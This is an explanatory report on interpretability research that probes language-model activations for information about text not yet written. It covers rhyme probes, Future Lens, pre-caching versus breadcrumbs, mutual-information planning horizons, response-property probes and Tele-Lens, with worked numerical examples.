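# Probing Language Models for Plans That Span Paragraphs and Documents

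## What is a plan inside a language model, and what does a probe measure?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the extended text becomes the input for the next step. This process doesn't require the model to work out any later text in advance, yet the output tends to stay coherent over long stretches. For example, the second line of a verse rhymes with the first, and an essay reaches the conclusion that its introduction set up. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, therefore want to know whether the numbers inside a model at one moment already carry information about sentences or paragraphs it has not yet produced. Their main tool is the probe, a small second model trained to predict some property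 of the text from those numbers.

The easiest way to find out what a model is planning is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before an answer. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects this to become less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to have methods that inspect a model's internals directly. Both companies are reporting on their own products, and Lindsey worries that monitoring will become less reliable but does not claim that it has already failed. The concern applies to unwritten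 reasoning in general, including plans for later text.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as vectors, which are simply lists of numbers. The model begins by looking up a vector for each token of its input, typically several thousand numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens: at the word "it", a head might fetch information from the noun that "it" stands for. A feed-forward network, usually abbreviated to MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there instead of replacing it, so the vector at position i after layer ℓ is

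h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and its value at one token and layer an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with every entry in its vocabulary, which yields one raw score, or logit, per token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

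Attention in these models runs only backwards, from a token to the ones before it. The activation at a given position therefore depends only on the text up to that position, and anything it contains about later text is the model's inference from that earlier text. Later tokens can attend to this position, so a model can compute something early, for instance at a line break, and leave the result in the residual stream for later tokens to use. A transformer could hold a plan this way without writing it down.

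### Training a linear probe

A linear probe takes an activation h and computes softmax(Wh + b). The matrix W has one row of weights for each answer the probe can give, and the vector b has one constant per answer. Suppose activations had only three entries and the probe had to predict whether the next line of a poem will end in "night" or "day". The activation is h = (2, 0, 1). The row for "night" is (1, −1, 0.5) and its constant is −0.5, so the score for "night" is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. The row for "day" is (0, 1, 0) and its constant is 0, so the score for "day" is 0. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, for "night" and about 0.12 for "day".

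Training starts from arbitrary weights and a set of examples whose answers the experimenter already knows. The error on each example, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the right answer. Here it is 0.13 if the line did end in "night" and 2.13 if it ended in "day". Training adjusts W and b slightly to lower the error, and repeats this over all the examples several times. The language model does not change during training.

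Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes of this kind on rhyming couplets. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and let the model under study complete them. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model should produce a line that ends in a word such as "night". The probe had to predict that last word from the activation at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. Ma and Rui trained the probe on 1,000 couplets and scored it on the other 200, since a probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training examples. They used the model's own completions as the correct answers because a probe that predicted Claude's original second lines would have partly measured how predictable Claude's verse is.

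The resulting accuracy measures only how well one type of probe, trained on one set of examples, extracts one label from one set of activations. Some of that accuracy may not depend on the activations at all. If 70% of the couplets ended in "night", a probe with every weight in W at zero could score 70% from b alone, so an accuracy figure means little without a baseline. The probe is deliberately restricted to a linear formula because a large network could draw new inferences from the numbers it receives, whereas a linear probe can only weight and add them.

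### Lenses, interventions and similarity scores

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It takes the activation from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own final conversion into token scores. This shows which next token would score highest if the computation stopped at that layer. Anthropic's more recent Jacobian lens is a related method. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output number responds to a small change in each input number, and the lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this lens to identify internal patterns, each tied to a particular word, that can be active without the word appearing in the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement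 that groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and largely discards the groups with poor readings. They find that it reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this as early work. All these lenses return single words, which are poorly suited to describing a plan that spans a paragraph.

Experimenters can also change an activation and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as one whose first line ends in "fright" and one whose first line ends in a word that doesn't rhyme with it. They then replace an activation in the first run with the one from the same place in the second. If the completion now rhymes with the second prompt's line, something in that activation influenced the rhyme. Steering adds a vector to the activation as the model writes, instead of replacing it. The vector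 is often the average activation over texts with some quality minus the average over texts without it.

A paragraph decoded from an activation can be compared with the real one using a text embedding model. The model converts each passage into a vector, and passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is a·b / (|a||b|), the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and 1/2 for (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) gives reference points for one setting. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote paragraphs a second time from the same context, the new versions scored 0.82 on average against the originals, while text from a blank prompt scored 0.20. The useful range there was therefore roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

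### Competing definitions of a plan

Pochinkov and colleagues define planning by a test, leaving aside whether a model plans the way a person does. Under their "decodability hypothesis", a model plans at a given scale if information about content at that scale can be decoded from its activations before it generates that content. They call any method that reconstructs future content from current activations better than chance a residual stream decoder. Such a decoder selects part of the residual stream, maps it to a prediction about later text, and includes a metric for scoring the prediction against what the model then writes. A ParaScope is a residual stream decoder that predicts the next paragraph. Theirs recovered about as much as one could guess from the paragraph's first five tokens.

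This definition is useful because researchers can test it without a theory of how the model works, but it is also broad. A model that has just read the instruction "write a paragraph about otters" will very likely have information about otters in its activations. If a decoder then produces a paragraph about otters from those activations, the result counts as evidence of planning, even though memory of the instruction would explain it equally well.

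Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. First, a sufficiently complex probe may infer a plan that is absent, because earlier and later text are correlated. For example, if an activation encodes only "recipe" and "onion soup", a probe trained on thousands of recipes can add the slicing, the stock and the simmering from its own training. Its output will resemble the true next paragraph even if the model had computed none of those steps. Second, a probe may miss a plan that exists, because the model may store it in a form that a linear map cannot read, or spread it over many tokens when the probe receives only one. Using a more powerful probe to avoid missing plans makes it more likely to report one that is absent.

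Ma and Rui use two definitions. A "planning-compatible representation" exists at a position and layer if a probe predicts the later word substantially better there than at other positions, so even this weaker definition requires more than decodability. A position and layer count as a "causally active planning site" only if swapping in the activation from a run with a different target rhyme substantially redirects the output toward that rhyme. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes could read the rhyme at the line break, but swapping activations there had almost no effect. One possible reason is that attention copies information about the rhyme word to the line break, but no later computation uses that copy. In this report, a decodable plan is information about later text that someone can read from activations before the model writes that text. The plan is causally active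 if altering it inside the model changes the later text accordingly.

Results from the stricter test also need careful interpretation. A patch at the line break leaves the word "fright" in place earlier in the prompt, where later tokens can still attend to it. A null result therefore shows that the model does not depend on that one location, but not that it has no plan anywhere. A positive result may reflect something other than a plan, because the patch replaces the whole activation, including anything else that differs between the two prompts.

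Even when a plan causally affects the text, the model could be producing that text in different ways. Pochinkov distinguishes explicit steering, in which the model represents some later state of the text and moves towards it, from implicit steering, in which it has no representation of an end and follows well-learned habits from one step to the next. Either could produce a coherent detective story, but they should respond differently to a disturbance. Suppose a story is building towards the butler's guilt, and an experimenter inserts a sentence that gives him an alibi. A model that steers explicitly should return to the butler's guilt, perhaps by having the alibi collapse, while one that steers implicitly would continue from the altered text and could just as well settle on another suspect. Pochinkov thinks the ParaScope results probably fit implicit steering better. Being able to decode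 later text is not enough to distinguish the two, because habits also make later text predictable.

### Narrow probes, broad probes and the planning horizon

The rhyme probe is narrow because it measures only the one thing that the experimenter chose in advance. A broad probe's output can describe many kinds of content. One of the decoders that Pochinkov and colleagues built is a broad probe. It relies on SONAR, a text autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a passage into one vector and a decoder turns the vector back into nearly the same passage. A linear map takes activations from the blank line before a paragraph and predicts the paragraph's SONAR vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. SONAR's decoder then turns the predicted vector into text, which can cover subjects as different as migraine and crowdfunding.

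Before the final decoding step, this probe multiplies an activation by a matrix, as the rhyme probe does. Its results are harder to assess because a decoded paragraph cannot be marked right or wrong like a rhyme prediction, so researchers have to choose how to measure its similarity to the real one. SONAR's decoder also produces text from any vector, even a poor one, so a reader cannot tell from the paragraph alone which details came from the activation.

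Both kinds of probe can estimate a planning horizon, which is how far ahead of the current token a given kind of information can still be decoded. The horizon for exact words is simple to measure. Researchers train a separate probe for each distance k to predict the token at position i + k from the activation at position i, then find the distance at which accuracy falls to that of a baseline built on word frequencies alone. The result applies only to the kind of information tested. A model may have a short horizon for words and a much longer one for topics, because a paragraph's topic may be decodable well before any particular word in it.

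## How many tokens ahead can be read from one activation?

Exact words are the easiest kind of later text to test for. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took single activations from ordinary documents and tried to recover the next four tokens from each. They used GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model far smaller than today's leading systems, so their numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but their methods and the problems with them are still relevant.

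### Future Lens

Given the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The activation at "in" must contain some information about "New", since that is the next token. Pal and colleagues wanted to know whether it also contains information about "York" and "City". They count offsets from zero, so "New" is at offset 0, "York" at 1 and "City" at 2.

Two of Pal and colleagues' methods are linear maps. One turns the 4,096 numbers of the activation into a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. The other predicts the final-layer activation at the later position, which GPT-J's output step then converts into token scores. They trained a separate map for each layer and each offset, using 100,000 positions from the Pile, GPT-J's training dataset.

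Their other two methods use activation patching. They run GPT-J on a generic prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replace the activation at its last token with the one from "in", and let the model continue. Nothing in the generic prompt points to New York, so if the model produces "New York City", the transplanted activation must have supplied it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the prompt's wording may be bad at bringing the information out. Pal and colleagues therefore also tried a learned prompt, in which ten trainable vectors replace the words. Training adjusts only these vectors, not GPT-J itself, to make the patched run predict the same tokens as the original run.

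At offset 1, the learned prompt recovered GPT-J's token more than 48% of the time at its best layers. At layer 14, the linear maps managed about 25% and the fixed prompt about 20%. Pal and colleagues also built a bigram baseline by counting which token follows which in 900,000 documents, and it was right 20.1% of the time. Some success at offset 1 needs no plan, because some tokens very often follow others, as "York" follows "New". At offset 3, the best accuracy was 46.9% with a learned prompt, 36.5% with a fixed one and roughly 15% with the linear maps.

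The learned prompt's accuracy barely drops between offset 1 and offset 3, probably because in both patching methods the model also receives the tokens that GPT-J wrote in between. To predict the token at offset 3, it has the transplanted activation and the three tokens before the target, and three tokens of a phrase are often enough to predict the fourth. The linear maps receive only the activation, so their 15% is a better guide to what one activation reveals at that distance, although a more flexible method might find information that a linear map misses. Pal and colleagues give a bigram baseline only for offset 1, so it is unclear how much the activation contributes to the 46.9%.

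The test positions were also presumably more predictable than average, because Pal and colleagues kept only those where GPT-J had predicted the document's next token correctly. Accuracy depended heavily on the model's confidence. At offset 1, the learned prompt was right 26% of the time when confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%. The successes don't seem to come mostly from names like New York City, which behave almost like single long words. Accuracy on names of several tokens was 44%, 42% and 37% at offsets 1, 2 and 3, no better than on other text.

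Next-token accuracy was highest at the last layer, while accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle, at layer 14 for the learned prompt. Pal and colleagues conclude that the middle layers encode the information about later tokens. This is plausible, because the last layers have to turn the vector into scores for the next token and need not preserve anything else. However, patching itself favours the middle layers. A transplanted activation can influence later tokens only through attention in the layers that follow it, so one placed after the last layer cannot influence them at all. An activation from a very early layer still has many layers to pass through, but it contains little information from the surrounding text. Layer 14 may therefore be where the information is easiest to use in a transplant, even if another layer contains more of it.

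Pal and colleagues stopped at four tokens and tested one model. Tele-Lens, a later method, extends the search to properties of a whole response.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training scores a language model at each position only on its prediction of the next token, so it isn't obvious why an activation would contain information about later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offer two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. In the breadcrumbs account, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information also helps later. For example, to predict "New" after "located in", GPT-J presumably has to identify the city, and that information also helps it predict "York".

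Training can produce pre-caching because later tokens attend to earlier activations. The error at position j therefore depends on what the model computed at every earlier position i. Write θᵢ for the model's weights as position i uses them, and ℓⱼ for the error at position j. Training moves the weights according to the gradient, which records how the total error changes when each weight changes slightly:

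gradient = sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs of positions with j ≥ i.

The terms with j = i improve each position's prediction of its own next token. The terms with j > i change the computation at position i to improve later predictions, and only these terms can train a model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues remove them by treating earlier activations as constants when calculating the gradient, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but training doesn't adjust the activations there to make them more useful for later predictions. The myopia gap, the extra error of a myopic model over an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

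Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task that should be nearly impossible without pre-caching. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. When the switch is off, the correct answer is just xₙ. When it is on, the correct answer is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

The model has two layers. It can do well by computing sin(10xₙ) in layer 1 at position n, which doesn't use the value, so that layer 2 at later positions can collect ten sines and add them. Otherwise, layer 2 has to compute all ten sines itself. At p = 0.3, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003, whereas myopic training reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. At p = 0.01, about 90% of the sines are never used in a later answer, but ordinary training still produced a model that computed them in advance. Its error was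 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

A linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) from the layer 1 activation at position n. Since sin(10x) has almost no linear relation to x, the probe could not have computed the sine from the input. This avoids the usual worry that a probe adds its own inferences, but it depends on a target that researchers designed for the purpose, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for a probe that predicts the topic of the next paragraph.

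On natural text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The cross-entropy loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier positions. Access to earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93, or 94% as much, in the myopic model, which had not learned to prepare information for later tokens. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it fell behind as the passage went on.

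Wu and colleagues also tested how much next-token accuracy the ordinary GPT-2 loses by preparing for later tokens. They trained a second model that used the ordinary model's activations for earlier tokens and optimized its own only for predicting the next token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. At this scale, most of the information about later text seems to be breadcrumbs.

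Larger models may differ. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from the Pythia family, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from the 70-million model upwards. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. But here they started from models that had already had ordinary training, so some of the gap could have arisen because the second round of training was too short to undo what the models had learned in the first. Current models are also far larger than any they trained, and passages of 64 tokens are too short to show whether a model prepares for a paragraph several hundred tokens away.

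The distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs concerns why a model computes something, not whether the model uses it. Breadcrumbs can have causal effects, since later positions do use them, and the 94% figure shows how useful they are. A decoder that recovers a later topic from an activation may therefore have found information that shapes the later text, even if the model computed it only to choose the next word.

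### Counting shared information

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025) wanted to measure planning horizons without training a probe to predict the later text. They object that a probe's score depends on how hard its target is to predict as well as on how much information the activations contain. When they tried probes on one of their own models, accuracy was clearly above chance only for the next token.

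They use mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that a summary of the activations over a prompt can take two values, A1 and A2, and that a summary of the model's state a few tokens later can be B1 or B2. Over 100 prompts the counts are:

| | B1 | B2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A2 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

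If the two summaries were unrelated, each cell would hold about 25 prompts, a share of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Mutual information compares the real shares with these expected ones:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

Each of the two cells with 40 prompts contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), about 0.271 bits. Each of the two cells with 10 prompts contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), about −0.132 bits. The total is 0.28 bits. It would be 0 bits if every cell held 25 prompts, and 1 bit if A1 always went with B1 and A2 with B2.

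Real activations are far too large for a table like this. In one experiment, the activations over a typical prompt contain 591,360 numbers, and no two prompts produce the same ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compress them with a vector-quantized autoencoder. An encoder network turns the activations into one short vector, and the method replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. A decoder network then estimates the original activations from that entry alone. Training rewards accurate estimates and penalizes codebooks whose entries are too alike or mostly unused. After training, the chosen entry's number serves as the code for that set of activations.

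To measure a horizon, they compute two codes for each example. The first, one of 256, summarizes the activations at every prompt position in every layer but the last. The second, one of 64, summarizes the final-layer activation at a later position, which determines the token the model writes there. At each offset, they count how often each pair of codes occurs together, compute the mutual information, and divide it by the largest value in the experiment. If the table above were the result at offset 0, and the counts at offset 10 were 30, 20, 20 and 30, the mutual information at offset 10 would be 0.029 bits and the normalized value about 0.10.

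Future Lens reads from a single activation, whereas the prompt code here covers the activations over the whole prompt. A long horizon by this measure therefore doesn't mean that any one activation contains the plan.

The compression discards a lot of information, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested it on artificial pairs of activations whose true mutual information they knew. The codes ranked the pairs correctly by mutual information at every codebook size they tried, and estimates from larger codebooks were closer to the true values. The ranking stayed correct even when 16 unrelated prompts represented the same underlying value.

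### Horizons in grammar, path-finding and web text

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on artificial tasks. One task was to continue sentences from an invented grammar whose local rules largely determine what may come next. The mutual information was highest at offset 0 and fell to about a fifth of that by offset 10. A model more than twice the size showed the same rapid decline.

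The results were different for the path-finding task, in which the prompt lists the connections of a small network in random order and the model has to write a route from node 1 to node 2. In one example, both "1 11 8 2" and "1 17 13 2" are correct. Short routes have two nodes between the start and the goal, and long ones have four. On short routes, the prompt code contained more information about the second of these nodes than about the first, even though the model writes the first one sooner. On long routes, the information stayed comparatively high for all four nodes.

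Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model partly works backwards from the goal, as a person might. This is sensible because the puzzles' design makes the last step easier to narrow down than the first. In the short version, four routes leave the start, and two of them are dead ends, but only two nodes connect to the goal.

They also compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token training, which teaches the model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Multi-token training produced a slightly slower decline in the grammar and slightly more even values on long routes, but no consistent difference overall. The task affected the results much more than the training objective did.

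The contrast may also be partly due to a difference in training. The training loss covered every token in the grammar task but only the answer in path-finding, so the path-finding model was not trained to predict the next token while reading the list of connections. Under Wu and colleagues' definitions, nearly everything useful it learned to compute over the list is therefore pre-caching. Language models are usually trained to predict every token, which is closer to the grammar task. The path-finding result shows that a transformer can prepare several steps ahead when the task requires it, but it is weak evidence that models do so when they write prose.

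There is no comparable horizon curve for natural text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and examined which earlier parts of a text, divided into 16-token blocks, share information with the model's current state. The most recent block and the last layers shared the most information with the activation that determines the next token, and most of the recent block's share came from its final position. Older blocks shared less, but still a measurable amount. These results describe how far back a model draws on its own computation, and provide little evidence about how far ahead it prepares. Ma and Rui, whose rhyme probes appeared in the previous section, test prediction of later words more directly with a control on general text.

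### Routes the model did not write

Each path-finding puzzle has two correct routes, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested whether the model has information about the correct route it leaves out of its answer. For the puzzles the model solved, they computed the mutual information between the prompt code and the unused correct route, then divided it by the mutual information between the prompt code and a decoy, a route of the same length that never reaches the goal. The routes share no intermediate nodes, so overlap with the written answer cannot explain a high ratio.

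| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: accuracy | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

With next-token training on short routes, the prompt code had 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy, which was a dead end. On long routes it had only 1.45 times as much. A ratio of 1 would mean that the activations favour the unused correct route no more than the decoy. These ratios don't measure how likely the model was to choose either route.

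Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness and take it as a sign that the model considers alternatives before committing to one. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model only marks the neighbours of the goal, node 2. The last intermediate node of every correct route appears next to node 2 in the prompt, and no decoy node does. Marking those neighbours would therefore be enough for the model to encode more information about the unused route than about the decoy, without tracing either from start to finish. Measuring the ratio for the first node of each route, which has no direct connection to the goal, could separate the two explanations.

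The fall from 7.60 to 1.45 is also hard to interpret because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues calculated the two ratios differently. For short routes, they gave each complete route one of 512 codes. Long routes have too many possible combinations for this, so they measured the information about each node separately and took the average. They suggest that branch information weakens as routes get longer, but some of the fall may come from the change in method. Comparing the models within long routes is safer. There, the multi-token model had both the higher ratio and the higher accuracy, although the next-token model led on both for short routes.

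Mutual information is an average over many examples, so none of these results can show what a model is preparing to write in response to a particular prompt. The codes have no readable meaning, so even a strong result shows how much information is shared but not what it is. A code with 64 possible values can also carry at most 6 bits, however much the activation contains. Each curve is scaled to its own maximum, so 0.2 in the grammar and 0.2 in path-finding may represent quite different amounts of information, and only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

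The measured horizon also depends on the compression. If a model always writes its most probable token, the prompt determines everything that follows, so the full activations over the prompt contain complete information about every later step. An exact measurement would show no decline at any distance. The decline in the grammar appears because 256 codes can keep only the most prominent differences between prompts, and those differences are less useful for predicting more distant tokens. A different compressor might keep different information and give the same model a longer or shorter horizon.

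## Can a narrow probe predict a property of the whole response?

Words more than a few tokens ahead are hard to recover from one activation, but some properties of a response don't depend on its exact wording. A model that has just read "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" might contain information that makes a long answer likely without containing any sentence of that answer. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested for such information and concluded that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied models that reason at length before answering and concluded that they plan only a short way ahead. The two groups chose different tasks, which explains much of the difference, but their findings on length are harder to reconcile.

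### Six properties of an answer

Dong and colleagues give a model a prompt x and save its activations at the last position of the prompt. The model then writes its response y, always choosing the most probable token. A fixed rule g turns the response into a label g(y), such as the number of tokens it contains. They train a small network to predict g(y) from the saved activations at one layer. If the network beats a trivial guess on responses it has not seen, they say the model shows response planning. This means that a plan can be decoded from the activations, but they leave open whether the model uses it.

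The label must not be obvious from the first token of the response, since ordinary next-token prediction would then explain a success. Dong and colleagues therefore discarded stories that mention the animal in their first two words and answers that open with the chosen option. They tested six properties:

| Property | Task for the model | Datasets | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow an ordinary instruction | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | Number of tokens, up to 1,000 |
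| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | GSM8K, MATH | Number of steps, up to 8 |
| Story character | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | TinyStories, ROCStories | One of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | One of five options |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | Correct or incorrect |
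| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then take a side | CREAK, FEVER | Verdict right or wrong |

"Answer confidence" is a misleading name, because the label records whether the answer was correct, not how sure the model was.

The main experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and their base models. Base models have only been trained to predict the next token, so Dong and colleagues gave them worked examples in the prompt. They used 60% of the data to train the probes, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. Each probe had one hidden layer, and they searched for the best layer of the language model to probe and the best number of hidden units.

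Dong and colleagues plot their scores but don't tabulate them. For length and reasoning steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values in the instruction-tuned models and more weakly in the base models. For the other four properties, the probes beat chance in both kinds of model. Dong and colleagues balanced the classes, so chance was 25% for the animal, 20% for the multiple-choice answer and 50% for the other two. The probes needed few hidden units, with performance levelling off at about 8 for correctness, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for the animal and the multiple-choice answer.

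A probe trained on one dataset also worked, though less accurately, on the other dataset for the same task, for instance on MATH after training on GSM8K. The probes had therefore learned more than the quirks of one dataset. However, a cue such as the number of quantities in a maths problem would also carry over from GSM8K to MATH, and a probe could use it to predict the number of steps even if the model had no plan.

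The best layer for probing depended on the property. Information about length and steps peaked in the middle layers and partly faded towards the end, while information about the animal and the chosen option peaked late. The probe predicted correctness about equally well at every layer except the first few. That would make sense if it were detecting how hard the question looks, which a model could represent long before it has worked out an answer.

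Dong and colleagues also compared models from four families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within a family, the probes did better on larger models, but size did not predict the ranking across families. They interpret the improvement within families as stronger planning in larger models. It could also arise because larger models give the probe longer activation vectors and may produce more regular responses.

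### The dip in the middle of a response

Dong and colleagues applied their probes for story character and correctness at evenly spaced points in each response. The probes' accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. The researchers suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context for the outcome to become clear again.

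The dip may instead come from the training data, which included activations from the end of the prompt and from responses cut off a few tokens before the animal, the chosen option or the end of the text. The probes were thus trained on many examples from the beginning of a response and from just before the key word, but apparently few from the middle. A probe usually does worse on activations unlike those in its training data, even if they contain the same information. Training a separate probe for each position would show whether the dip is real.

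The cut responses could also inflate the scores for length and steps if the test data included them, as the description of the splits suggests. Suppose a test set contains four responses at their starting points, with 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens left to write, and the same four responses again with 10 tokens left. A probe that always predicts 250 at the start and 10 near the end does not distinguish between prompts. Its predictions still have a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the true values, where 1 means that the points fall on a rising straight line. This effect can't explain the results for the animal and for correctness, where accuracy was high at the first token, but Dong and colleagues don't report first-token results separately for length or steps.

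### Tele-Lens and the last step of a calculation

Xu and colleagues call their probe Tele-Lens and apply it throughout the chain of thought. It changes an activation H into a new vector H̃, which the model's own output matrix L then converts into token probabilities:

H̃ = GeLU((H + E(δ))A)B

P = softmax(H̃L).

The matrix A compresses the activation to 256 numbers and B expands it again. GeLU, a smooth function applied between them, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. E(δ) is a learned vector that specifies how many tokens ahead the probe predicts. Training adjusts A, B and E but not L. A and B form a low-rank adapter, which passes everything through a narrow bottleneck to reduce the number of weights. In Qwen3-32B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers, A and B together have 2.6 million weights, a tenth as many as one full matrix would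 have.

Xu and colleagues trained separate adapters for three targets. One predicts each of the next eight tokens. Another predicts the total length of the chain of thought, with a single number as its output in place of token probabilities. The last predicts the final answer, without E(δ), and for this they needed tasks in which a single token identifies the answer. They used 12:

- Three puzzles that require an explicit procedure: Parity (does a digit occur an even or odd number of times?), Cycle (does a path connect two points in a network?) and Subsum (what is the last digit of the largest sum one can make from a list without using neighbouring numbers?).
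- Five sets of maths and logic problems: GSM8K, MATH, AIME, MuSR and Zebra. GPT-4.1 wrote wrong options to turn the maths problems into multiple-choice questions.
- Four sets of questions that depend mostly on knowledge or reading: CommonsenseQA, MMLU, QuALITY and GPQA.

The two models were Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Xu and colleagues trained on the 12 tasks with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in the right format. The trained model's chains of thought averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B. Xu and colleagues treat the trained model as an upper bound on planning for these tasks because its reasoning is shorter and more regular.

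In Parity, both models count through the digits one by one. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.51 in each model. After the last digit, it gave 0.97 in the 7B model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. The last digit had been in the prompt from the beginning, so a model that looked one digit ahead could have computed the answer sooner. The running count alone would not have helped much, because the last digit seems about as likely to be the target digit as not. The target digit makes up 27 of the 55 digits in the two examples that Xu and colleagues print. In Cycle, too, the answer became readable only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

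This is good evidence that the models had not worked out the answer in advance, but they could hardly have done so. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B got 46.8% of the Parity problems right, no better than guessing. A person starting a long multiplication may know exactly which steps to take without knowing the result. A model could similarly have a plan for the procedure, which the final-answer probe cannot detect.

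The probe for following tokens comes closer to testing that. Xu and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the true token is among the probe's top five predictions. In the 7B model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then declined, especially on MMLU and GPQA. It stayed higher for longer on tasks such as Parity and Cycle, where the chain of thought follows a fixed pattern. The model could therefore have some information about the next steps of a procedure without having its result, although a familiar format makes later tokens predictable without much planning. Accuracy was much lower in Qwen3-32B, especially on the structured tasks.

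### When an answer is readable from the start

On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, Tele-Lens could predict the final answer better than chance within the first few tokens of the chain of thought. CommonsenseQA is also one of the two datasets that Dong and colleagues used for multiple-choice answers, so the two papers broadly agree on the task they share. A model's activations may contain the answer before it writes an explanation if it can answer the question in one pass through its layers, but they can't if the answer depends on results that the model has to write down first. Dong and colleagues did not test any task like Parity.

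Xu and colleagues consider the early signal a "gist" rather than a precise plan, because on almost every task the early probe was less accurate than the same model answering directly without a chain of thought. The comparison is unfair to the probe, which has to find the answer in a single activation while the model is beginning to write something else. A model answering directly can use all its layers to produce the answer.

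The early signal was reliable enough to be useful on some questions. In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues skipped the chain of thought whenever the probe predicted an answer with high confidence within the first five tokens. With Qwen3-32B and their stricter confidence threshold, this skipped 16.2% of the chains on CommonsenseQA, 12.4% on MMLU and none on Parity. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points, but the method skipped 2.8% of chains overall, so it could not have lowered accuracy much.

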